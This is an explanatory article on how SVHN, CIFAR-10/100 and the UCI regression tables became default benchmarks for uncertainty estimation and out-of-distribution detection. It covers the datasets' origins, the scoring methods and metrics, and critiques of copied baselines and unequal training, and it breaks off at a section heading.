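# SVHN, CIFAR and the UCI repository as test data for uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection

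## The datasets and the scores computed on them

SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a few tables from the UCI repository are small public datasets. Their makers intended them for ordinary prediction tasks, such as reading a digit, naming an object or estimating a number from a row of measurements. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used them to compare methods that estimate a model's uncertainty or flag inputs unlike its training data. The second task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, and OOD inputs come from a different one.

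A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If it is given a photograph of a house number from SVHN, the right answer is "none of these", but the network has no such output. Its last layer produces ten raw numbers, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into ten probabilities that add up to one. Some animal or vehicle therefore gets the highest probability, whatever the picture shows.

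Softmax can give one class a high probability even when the evidence for every class is weak. It gives class k the probability exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes, where z is the logit. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Logits of −5, −8 and −9 represent weak evidence for every class, but they give the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

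An OOD detector is meant to catch such cases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual set-up. A scoring function takes an input, the trained network and the training data, and returns one number, which is compared with a threshold to determine whether the input counts as OOD. They distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model never trained on, as with the house number. Under covariate shift, the input looks different, but its correct label is still one of the trained classes, as with a cartoon of a frog.

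### Where the data come from

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the two CIFAR datasets, which date from 2009 and are named after the project's funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, split evenly over ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but divides its images into 100 classes of 600 each. These classes are grouped into 20 superclasses, such as fish, trees and household furniture.

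CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, but some of their classes are closely related. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from both "automobile" and "truck". By the class definitions, a pickup truck is therefore out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, though many people would accept "truck" as a correct label.

Both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University built that collection by entering tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. Each image was labelled with the search term used to find it, so the labels were unreliable. For CIFAR, students paid by the hour checked the images found under each term and removed those that didn't match it, along with line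 drawings and pictures without a single prominent object.

Nobody did that for the parent collection. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found racial and misogynistic slurs among its categories, with photographs of people filed under them. They also objected that the people pictured had never consented. By the collection's own description, 23% of its 79 million images have people in them. The press reported on the paper, and the creators withdrew the collection within days. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they blamed the automatic use of WordNet nouns. They said they had not cleaned up the data instead because, with 80 million images, each too small for people to recognise easily, manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and to delete their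 copies.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are still available from Krizhevsky's page, although their parent collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, has been withdrawn. Neither class list contains a slur, but CIFAR-100 has the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman, so the complaint that people were pictured without their consent also applies to it. The page also links to a file that maps each CIFAR-100 image to its position in Tiny Images, but the file is of little use to anyone who has deleted that collection as requested.

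SVHN (Street View House Numbers) grew out of Google's effort to read the numbers on buildings in its street-level photographs, so that an address would lead to the right location and camera angle. For *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) ran an automatic detector over images from urban areas in various countries, with a low threshold to avoid collecting only the easy signs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then screened the results and transcribed the digits. Because of the low threshold, 99% of the patches they looked at were false positives.

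SVHN has 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 somewhat easier ones for extra training, in ten classes from 0 to 9. Netzer and colleagues released both the original house-number images and a cropped version, in which each digit fills a 32-by-32 colour image. OOD research uses the cropped version. CIFAR images have the same format, so a CIFAR network can process SVHN images unchanged. The best system in the 2011 paper classified 90.6% of the test digits correctly, compared with an estimated 98% for humans.

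Unlike SVHN and CIFAR, the UCI repository is an archive of many datasets. David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, set it up as an ftp archive in 1987, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's own history. He told UCI (2019) that he started with a few datasets from a fellow student and publicised the archive only once it had at least 25. An index file from March 1990, UCI Repository Of Machine Learning Databases (1990), lists 48 databases totalling less than six megabytes. By 2019 the repository had 469 datasets and more than 38,000 citations since 1998. The UCI Machine Learning Repository now reports 690 datasets.

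Uncertainty research uses about ten of the UCI datasets, all of them regression tables, where the model predicts a number. One is the red-wine part of the Wine Quality data. Each row lists physicochemical measurements of a Portuguese vinho verde, from which the model predicts the wine's quality score. Researchers train on most of the rows and test on the rest, so the standard test contains no OOD inputs. It measures how good the model's uncertainty estimates are on data from the same distribution as the training data.

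### Two kinds of uncertainty

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue for distinguishing at least two sources of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome, so more training data would not remove it. For example, tasters can give different scores to two bottles of wine with identical measurements. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data could remedy. A model whose training data include only three very sweet wines has little basis for scoring a fourth. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters after training.

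The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects the two terms to an old dispute over whether a probability is a stable frequency or a degree of belief, and argues that which uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on how the problem is set up, including the inputs and their resolution, and SVHN has a good example. Netzer and colleagues took digits that their best model had misread and tried to read them themselves at the original resolution. They correctly read 82% of the digits up to 25 pixels tall and all of those taller than 75 pixels. For someone who has only the small blurred crop, the ambiguity is aleatoric, because more blurred crops would not settle whether a given smudge is a 1 or a 7. The same ambiguity is reducible for someone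 who can go to the house and look at the number.

Epistemic uncertainty is the kind one would expect to be high when a CIFAR-10 network is given an image of a house number. This is why papers on uncertainty often report OOD detection scores.

### How the methods get a number out of a network

One family of methods estimates how much a prediction would vary if training had gone slightly differently. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. It predicts by averaging the outputs over many settings of the weights, each counted in proportion to its probability given the training data. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a network of useful size, so practical versions approximate it.

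MC dropout (MC for Monte Carlo, meaning random sampling) is an approximation that takes little compute. Dropout switches off random units during training, originally to prevent overfitting. MC dropout also switches off random units at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times and measures the spread of the outputs.

A deep ensemble is a cruder method that often works better. Researchers train several networks separately from different random starting points, average their predictions and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Its method trains each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss that a model minimises on average by predicting the true probabilities.

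Several predictions for the same input can, in principle, be used to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble of two networks has to choose between cat and dog. If both give 50% to each, the average is 50–50 and the networks agree, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the average is again 50–50, but all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. The standard calculation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which equals one bit for a 50–50 split and zero for a certainty. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. The total is one bit in both examples, all of it aleatoric in the first and epistemic in the second.

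The other methods need only a single trained network. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top class, and flags an input when it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. That paper also coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which calls the baseline nontrivial to surpass. In 2025, Li and colleagues still counted it among the most competitive scores. It works to the extent that foreign inputs tend to produce smaller gaps between logits than familiar ones do, an empirical pattern that the softmax function does not guarantee.

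Feature-distance scores look one layer further back. The layer before the logits turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features, and images of the same class tend to land near one another in that space. The Mahalanobis score finds the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class c and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary. For a new input with features e(x) it computes

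d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

the squared distance to the closest class centre, with directions in which training features vary a lot counting for less. A large d(x) suggests an OOD input. Nearest-neighbour scores skip the class centres and measure the distance from e(x) to the closest training images, or to the fiftieth closest, say. That avoids the assumption that each class forms a neat Gaussian cloud, at the price of keeping the training features around.

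### How researchers grade the numbers

A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions to which it gives 80% probability are correct, and likewise at every other probability level. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. One that gives every CIFAR-10 image a 10% probability for each of the ten classes is perfectly calibrated on the balanced test set, but its predictions don't help tell the classes apart.

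Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, averaged over the test set. It measures calibration and informativeness together, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class contributes 0.11 to the average, 0.5 contributes 0.69, and 0.01 contributes 4.6, all before dividing by the number of test examples, so a few confident errors can make an otherwise good average much worse.

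On the UCI tables the outcome is a continuous number, and the model gives it a probability density. If the model predicts a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the NLL of the true value y is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

If a prediction is off by 2 units, the NLL is 2.92 with σ = 1, 2.11 with σ = 2, and 3.24 with σ = 10. It is lowest when the predicted uncertainty σ equals the size of the error. Unlike the NLL for classification, this one can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. Its value also depends on the units of y, so NLLs from different datasets can't be compared directly.

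The usual measure for OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct flags against the rate of false flags as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If OOD inputs are meant to score higher, 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every OOD input scores above every ID input.

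Suppose three ID images get OOD scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images get 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD image has the higher score. The ID images at 0.1 and 0.2 score below all three OOD images, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The ID image at 0.6 scores below the OOD images at 0.7 and 0.9 but above the one at 0.5, which adds two. The total is eight of nine, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

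That count depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all six by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.89. If each score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, then after the division the classifier gives its top class a probability between 0.991 and 0.999 on every image, including the house numbers, even though all its classes are animals or vehicles. AUROC therefore carries no information about calibration.

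Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a small classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned the noise to some digit with an average probability of 91%. That confidence was far too high, but the AUROC for telling the noise from real digits was still 0.90, because the real digits mostly got even higher probabilities.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects the AUROCs that several papers reported between 2018 and 2020. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.899, 0.906 and 0.918 in three of those papers. A deep ensemble reached 0.933 and a Mahalanobis score 0.939. The networks are old now, but even with them the simplest score ranks about nine in ten pairs of a CIFAR-10 and an SVHN image correctly, so other methods can improve only on the remaining tenth. The ensemble and Mahalanobis figures come from different papers with different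 baselines, so the gap of 0.006 between them is hard to interpret.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%) sets the threshold so that 95% of one group is classified correctly, and reports the error rate on the other group. Papers differ on which group they hold at 95%, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the OOD score of 0.7 in the example were 0.55 instead. With so few images, "95%" has to mean all three. A threshold that passes all three ID images must lie above 0.6, and it misses two of the three OOD images, an error of 67%. A threshold that catches all three OOD images must lie below 0.5, and it wrongly flags one of the three ID images, an error of 33%. Either figure could appear in a table as FPR@95. AUROC stays the same if the groups are swapped and the sign of the scores is flipped, so it doesn't have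 this problem.

Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group far outnumbers the other, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs. A test on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets has 10,000 ID images and 26,032 OOD ones, so 72% of the inputs are OOD. Few deployed systems face a proportion that high. Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs, which would be a strong result on the benchmark. If only 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, it will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

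## How these datasets became the default, and the case for them

The UCI tables became a standard test of uncertainty through three papers, with the second and third each reusing the experiment from the paper before. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) ran the first experiment in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their method, PBP, approximates a Bayesian neural network by keeping a mean and a variance for every weight and updating both as it goes through the training data. They tested it on ten regression tables, which they introduce simply as "publicly available data sets". The smallest, on yacht hydrodynamics, has 308 rows, and the largest has 515,345.

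Their results table lists the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the prediction error; the log-likelihood, which is the NLL with its sign reversed; and the running time. PBP was designed largely for speed. On the Boston housing dataset it took 13 seconds, while a rival method based on variational inference, which approximates the true distribution over the weights with a simpler one, took 1,035.

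Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested PBP's variances in a separate active learning experiment. Each method started with 20 labelled rows and added nine more, one at a time, always choosing the row with the most uncertain prediction. If the uncertainty estimates are informative, training on those rows should reduce error more than training on random ones. On the yacht dataset, PBP's error ended at 4.06 with chosen rows and 5.39 with random ones.

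The next two papers reused the results table but not the active-learning test. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) repeated the set-up with MC dropout and printed the earlier figures for PBP and variational inference beside their own. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell then did the same for deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, copying the PBP and dropout figures from the two earlier papers. They left out variational inference because PBP and dropout had already beaten it on these benchmarks. By 2017, Gal, Hron and Kendall were calling the set-up "the popular UCI benchmark" in *Concrete Dropout*.

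Copying results also spread a mistake. Gal and Ghahramani first reported standard errors that were 4.5 times too large. They may have printed standard deviations by accident, since they used 20 random splits and the square root of 20 is about 4.5. In October 2016 they added a correction that changed the standard error of dropout's RMSE on Boston housing from 0.85 to 0.19. The deep ensembles paper gives 0.85, and so does a table published three years after the correction in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019). Filos and colleagues compiled the table from other papers' results to argue that the field relied too heavily on UCI.

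The image tests come from several papers. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their baseline for CIFAR networks on photographs of scenes and on random noise, not on SVHN. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) also trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before taking the maximum softmax probability. They drew most of their OOD images from TinyImageNet and LSUN, two collections of larger photographs, which they cropped or shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. Lee and colleagues (2018), who introduced the Mahalanobis score, trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used TinyImageNet and LSUN as OOD data for all of these networks, and added SVHN for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN network.

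The pairing of SVHN with CIFAR-10 is older than that. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the usual direction today, to see whether predictions become less certain when the test data are very different from the training data. Their only comment on the choice of datasets is that both contain 32-by-32 colour images, one of digits and the other of objects. They had no true probabilities for comparison, so they plotted how spread out the predictions were and found that the ensemble was less overconfident than MC dropout on the unfamiliar images.

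### Why the default holds

Researchers testing a new method on the ten UCI datasets can copy the published results for PBP, dropout and ensembles, which saves a lot of work. On any other dataset they have to run all three themselves, and readers may suspect that they tuned the competitors less than the new method.

Reusing a dataset also lets researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) proposes replacing the many random passes of MC dropout with one calculation, and tests this by repeating Gal and Ghahramani's experiment with the same network. On Boston housing, the NLL is nearly the same, 2.57 with 10,000 random passes and 2.56 with the single calculation. Prediction time falls from 2.51 seconds to 0.04.

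For images, the matching format has a similar benefit. A researcher who wants to test a CIFAR network on LSUN has to crop or shrink the LSUN images, and if they are shrunk, the detector may be reacting to the shrinking. SVHN images need neither step because they are already the same size as CIFAR images.

Small datasets also require less computation, which matters most for ensembles. Filos and colleagues point out that the computation needed to train an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks and is prohibitive in some applications. In *HybridFlow*, Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) report that one of their baseline networks trains on Boston housing in 0.19 minutes, or about 11 seconds, and an ensemble of five takes just under a minute. Training a single baseline network to estimate the distance of every pixel in a photograph of a room takes about 25 hours on one GPU, so training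 five one after another would take more than five days.

Computing demands limited the comparisons from the start. The deep ensembles paper includes results on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, but evaluates only ensembles there, citing computational constraints. All of its comparisons with MC dropout use small datasets.

Reviewers' expectations are harder to document. Filos and colleagues write that researchers "find it hard to publish results" in Bayesian deep learning without a comparison on UCI. They give no count of rejected papers, but they speak from experience publishing in the field, and one of them, Yarin Gal, co-wrote the MC dropout paper. They blame the lack of other common benchmarks with well-tuned baselines. The problem is circular, because a new benchmark gets well-tuned baselines only once many people use it.

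Software now comes with these datasets built in. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of uncertainty methods with 27 ready-to-use datasets. One loader covers nine UCI regression tables. The library also includes several variants of CIFAR, and it offers SVHN as an OOD set, with the same validation and test split as OpenOOD, a widely used framework for comparing OOD detectors. This spares researchers the "dataset plumbing", as Lafage and colleagues intended. The library also makes it just as easy to load larger and harder OOD sets meant for ImageNet models, so software could also help people move away from the default.

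Newer papers still use these datasets. In *Implicit Generative Prior for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Liu and Wang (2024) test their method on ten UCI datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and compare it with PBP, dropout and ensembles, among other methods. Van Katwyk and Bergen use 12 UCI datasets under what they call "a standard experimental protocol", citing both of the 2015 papers. However, they train on 80% of the rows in each split, where Hernández-Lobato and Adams used 90%, so their results aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

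Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, compare their OOD detector with four earlier methods on one performance measure, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their method scores 0.999, two of the earlier methods score 0.996, and the other two have no entry. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still train on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and use SVHN as one of the OOD sets, but also report results on ImageNet.

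### What small data make possible

An experiment that takes 11 seconds has scientific advantages over one that takes a day, most obviously that a researcher can repeat it more easily.

Gal and Ghahramani's results for Boston housing show why repeating a test on different splits matters. MC dropout's RMSE averaged 2.97 over 20 random splits, close to PBP's average of 3.01, but the middle half of dropout's results ranged from 2.45 to 3.35. On a single split, dropout's RMSE could easily have been well below or well above PBP's average.

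Researchers often have only one training run of a large model. Park and colleagues average three training runs for each of their CIFAR results, but they use a single ready-made network for the full ImageNet, so their ImageNet results can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

Ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a method at a time to see which ones matter, multiply the computing time further. Ten variants with five random seeds each make 50 training runs, which on the same GPU take about nine minutes at 11 seconds a run and 52 days at 25 hours a run. If only large-scale results counted, many university groups could not properly check their own methods, let alone anyone else's.

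Small datasets have arguably been most useful for checking other people's methods. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) reran MC dropout on the UCI tables under the same conditions as methods reported to beat it, and found that it matched or outperformed them. The result reflects badly on the UCI literature, but researchers are much less likely to run such checks when every rerun takes days of computation.

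Small datasets also let researchers compare an approximate Bayesian method with a nearly exact one, which is close to impossible at scale. The usual reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where weights are probable given the data. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and takes the endpoint as a candidate for the next sample. With enough samples, the collection approaches the true distribution over the weights, but every small step requires a calculation over the whole training set.

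Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested PBP on 20 points scattered around a cubic curve, a problem small enough that they could draw 30,000 samples with HMC and treat the result as the ground truth. PBP came much closer to it than variational inference did. They used HMC as the reference again for the active-learning test on the UCI tables, with only ten hidden units in the network.

Izmailov, Vikram, Hoffman and Wilson took the idea much further in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They ran HMC on a small modern image network for CIFAR-10 and on networks for several UCI tables. The CIFAR-10 experiment used hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and made millions of passes through the training data. That is a lot of computing for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and it suggests that the same experiment is far out of reach for a large model.

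They found that a nearly exact Bayesian network predicts better on ordinary test data than either a conventionally trained network or a deep ensemble, but does surprisingly badly under covariate shift, such as added noise or blur. They also found that deep ensembles match HMC's predictions more closely than standard variational inference does. This bears on an old argument, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had presented ensembles as a *non-Bayesian* alternative, whereas variational inference is Bayesian by construction. HMC provided a common reference for comparing the two methods in a dispute that would otherwise have stayed largely philosophical.

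HMC is limited as a reference because it gives the right answer only for a particular network and a particular prior (the distribution over the weights before training). The result on shifted images shows that HMC itself does badly on blurred photographs, so a method that matches it closely can do badly on them too.

A separate argument for the UCI tables is that they are regression problems. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) thinks the field relies on them too much but that abandoning them "may also be a mistake". He notes that most recent work on Bayesian deep learning is about classifying images. If every misclassification counts equally, a classifier can do no worse on a given image than pick the wrong class, while a regression model can be wrong by any amount. Testing on regression can therefore expose failures that classification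 would miss.

Farquhar also co-wrote the 2019 critique of UCI, and the method he develops in the thesis does worse on the UCI tables than methods that need more computation, so he has no obvious motive for defending them. But he concludes only that anyone who drops UCI should replace it with other regression problems, which supports regression tests in general and these particular tables only indirectly.

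### Easy tests as a necessary condition

The remaining argument asks much less of the datasets. It grants that success on CIFAR-10 against SVHN proves little and holds that failure still counts. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A good general-purpose OOD detector would be able to tell house numbers from animals and vehicles.
2. The experiment was a fair test of that ability.
3. Method X could not tell them apart.
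4. So method X is not a good general-purpose OOD detector.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is hard to deny for a detector presented as general. People can easily tell a photograph of a house number from one of a frog. The best-known success of this reasoning involves generative models that estimate how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, some of these models assign higher probability to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. Researchers learned more from that failure than they would have from another score of 0.99.

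The premise is weaker for UCI than for SVHN. Farquhar describes the UCI tables as a setting that does not particularly suit Bayesian deep learning, because the strengths of neural networks matter little there. A method designed for large image models may do badly on the 308-row yacht dataset, but that counts against it only if someone wants to use it on small tables.

The second premise fails in practice. MC dropout looked inferior on UCI in several papers, and Mukhoti and colleagues traced this to unequal training conditions: competing methods had often been trained until they stopped improving, while dropout had been trained for a fixed number of steps. The poor scores were real, but they reflected the length of training. Researchers need to rule out such explanations before discarding a method for failing an easy test, which takes little compute on datasets this small.

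The third premise requires a pass mark. An AUROC of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a failure by any standard, but an AUROC of 0.92 is not a failure in the relevant sense just because a competitor has 0.94. A necessary condition can rule out methods that don't meet it but can't rank those that do, so the argument doesn't cover comparisons like 0.92 against 0.94, which make up most results tables.

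Passing is also some evidence that a detector is good, but usually not much. Suppose the test is so easy that 99% of good detectors pass it and 90% of bad ones do too. If a method is initially as likely to be good as bad, a pass raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 52%, while a failure lowers it to about 9%. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry holds for any test that nearly every method passes.

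All three methods with scores in Salhab and colleagues' table pass by any reasonable standard. The necessary-condition argument would have justified rejecting a method that scored 0.6. But it gives no reason to prefer the method that scored 0.999 to the two that scored 0.996, or to expect any of them to flag a pickup truck as out-of-distribution.

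## Regression on the UCI datasets as a test of uncertainty

The UCI experiment checks whether a model's error bars are the right size on rows that resemble its training rows. Hernández-Lobato and Adams chose these ten tables for it in 2015:

| Table | What the model predicts | Rows | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | house values in a district | 506 | 13 |
| Concrete | compressive strength | 1,030 | 8 |
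| Energy efficiency | a building's energy load | 768 | 8 |
| Kin8nm | position of a robot arm | 8,192 | 8 |
| Naval propulsion | wear in a ship's gas-turbine plant | 11,934 | 16 |
| Power plant | electrical output | 9,568 | 4 |
| Protein structure | error of a predicted structure | 45,730 | 9 |
| Red wine | quality score | 1,599 | 11 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | resistance of the hull | 308 | 6 |
| Year Prediction MSD | release year of a song | 515,345 | 90 |

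The procedure for each table is as follows:

1. Pick 90% of the rows at random for training and keep the other 10% for testing.
2. Rescale the inputs and the target to have mean zero and unit variance.
3. Train a network with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the two largest tables).
4. For each test row, compute a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, and convert them back to the original units.
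5. Compute the RMSE and the average NLL over the test rows.
6. Repeat with new random splits, usually 20 in all, and average the results.

The networks are tiny. The one for Boston housing has 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, which makes 751 weights and biases to fit to about 455 rows. Many researchers skip the song table and use only the other nine datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues, for example, found that tuning on the song table took too long.

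The NLL of one row is again ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Results tables, including those below, usually give the log-likelihood instead, so higher values are better.

### How far apart two methods have to be

On Boston housing, Filos and colleagues report a log-likelihood of −2.46 ± 0.25 for MC dropout and −2.41 ± 0.25 for deep ensembles. One can calculate from the log-likelihood formula how few rows are needed to produce this gap of 0.05.

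A row whose true value lies one σ from the prediction contributes 1/2 through the second term, and a row at three σ contributes 9/2, which is 4 more. A Boston test set has about 51 rows, so moving one row from one σ to three changes the average by 4/51, or about 0.08, which is more than the gap between the two methods.

Averaging over 20 splits dilutes the effect, because a given row lands in only about two of the 20 test sets. Its expected effect on the final figure is 4/506, or 0.008, so it would take six or seven such rows to produce the gap. A single row at ten σ can still produce the gap by itself, because it contributes about 50 more than it would at one σ, and 50/506 is about 0.1.

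Mukhoti and colleagues report the same dropout result as −2.46 ± 0.06 and label the 0.06 a standard error. The 0.25 reported elsewhere for dropout is about four times as large. Allowing for rounding, that fits the dropout paper's mistake of labelling standard deviations as standard errors, which later tables repeated. The ensemble's 0.25 is probably a standard deviation too. Even if both standard errors are about 0.06, the gap of 0.05 is too small to separate the methods.

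Even a correct standard error means less than it seems to, because the splits overlap. Two random training sets of 455 Boston rows have about 410 rows in common, but the usual formula divides the standard deviation by √20, as if the 20 splits were independent samples. Running 2,000 splits would make the standard error ten times smaller without adding any data. At best, the standard error measures how well 20 splits estimate the average over all possible splits of the same 506 rows. It doesn't measure how the two methods would compare on another 506 rows.

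Random splitting also tests some rows more often than others. The chance that a row is in none of the 20 test sets is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so about 60 of the Boston rows are never used for testing.

Running both methods on the same splits and taking the difference in their scores on each split would help, because a hard test set lowers both scores. Someone who copies an average from an older paper can't calculate these differences.

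### What the log-likelihood adds to the RMSE

Researchers report the log-likelihood because, unlike the RMSE, it depends on σ. How much it adds in practice is easy to check. Suppose a model uses the same σ for every row. Its average log-likelihood is highest when σ equals its RMSE, and the value is then

−log(RMSE) − 1.42.

For dropout on the power-plant table, the RMSE is 4.02, so the formula gives a log-likelihood of −2.81. The reported value is −2.80. On yacht, the formula gives −1.52 and the reported value is −1.55. The errors on kin8nm and naval are so small that their printed RMSEs are too coarse to use, but on each of the other seven tables dropout's log-likelihood is within 0.07 of the formula's value. The comparison is approximate because it applies the formula to averages over splits, but it suggests that varying σ from row to row, as dropout does, adds almost nothing to what one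 well-chosen constant would achieve.

Deep ensembles, by contrast, have a better log-likelihood than the constant-σ formula gives on all seven tables, by margins from 0.03 on wine to 0.78 on energy. Their log-likelihood is also better than dropout's on five of the tables, although their RMSE is worse on all seven. So their error bars vary usefully between rows, and the log-likelihood reflects this.

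Much of the ensembles' advantage over dropout may come from modelling noise (aleatoric uncertainty) better, rather than from better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Each network in the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues outputs a variance for every row, so it can learn that some rows are noisier than others. The dropout model has a single noise level for the whole table, plus whatever spread the random passes produce. Testing this explanation would require giving both methods the same noise model.

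One of the 13 inputs in the Boston housing dataset is a transformation of the share of Black residents in each town, which makes the dataset an awkward choice for a routine test, whatever its statistical merits.

The naval data come from a simulator and have almost no noise. A density can grow without limit as σ shrinks, so on such data the score depends heavily on how small a σ the method allows. The ensembles' log-likelihood of 5.63 corresponds to errors of about a thousandth. Scores differ by whole units on naval but by hundredths on Boston, so an average of log-likelihoods across datasets mostly reflects the naval result.

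Wine scores are whole numbers, but the models predict a continuous density. A model could therefore raise its log-likelihood without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on 5, 6 and 7, even if it predicted the scores no better. Gaussian predictions gain little from this, and well-tuned methods mostly score between −0.9 and −1.0 on this table.

### Unequal training

The unequal training that Mukhoti and colleagues found when they reran MC dropout is a bigger problem than any flaw in the tables. The original experiment also compared speed, so it trained every network for only 40 epochs (passes through the training data), which Mukhoti and colleagues call the timed setting. Some later papers trained their new method to convergence and compared it with older results from the timed setting.

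The rerun trained dropout for 4,000 epochs. A second variant also used a grid search to choose the dropout rate and noise level, comparing settings on a held-out 20% of the training rows. On the energy dataset, longer training lowered dropout's RMSE from 1.66 to 1.08, and adding the grid search lowered it to 0.54. Its log-likelihood rose from −1.99 to −1.72 and then to −1.21. Results on the wine and power plant datasets hardly changed.

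One of the competitors was VMG, a variational method that lets the weights within a layer vary together. VMG has a better log-likelihood than the 40-epoch dropout results on five of the nine datasets and ties on Boston, but it beats tuned dropout on only two. The first comparison would have suggested that VMG was an advance, but VMG had trained to convergence while dropout had stopped after 40 epochs.

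In the rerun, PBP-MV, an extension of PBP, still has a better log-likelihood than dropout on five of the nine datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues took the competing methods' results from earlier papers, so the comparison equalises training length but not tuning effort. Gal, who co-wrote the rerun, also co-invented MC dropout. None of this affects the main finding that, on several datasets, tuning changed a single method's score by more than the usual difference between methods.

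### Gap splits

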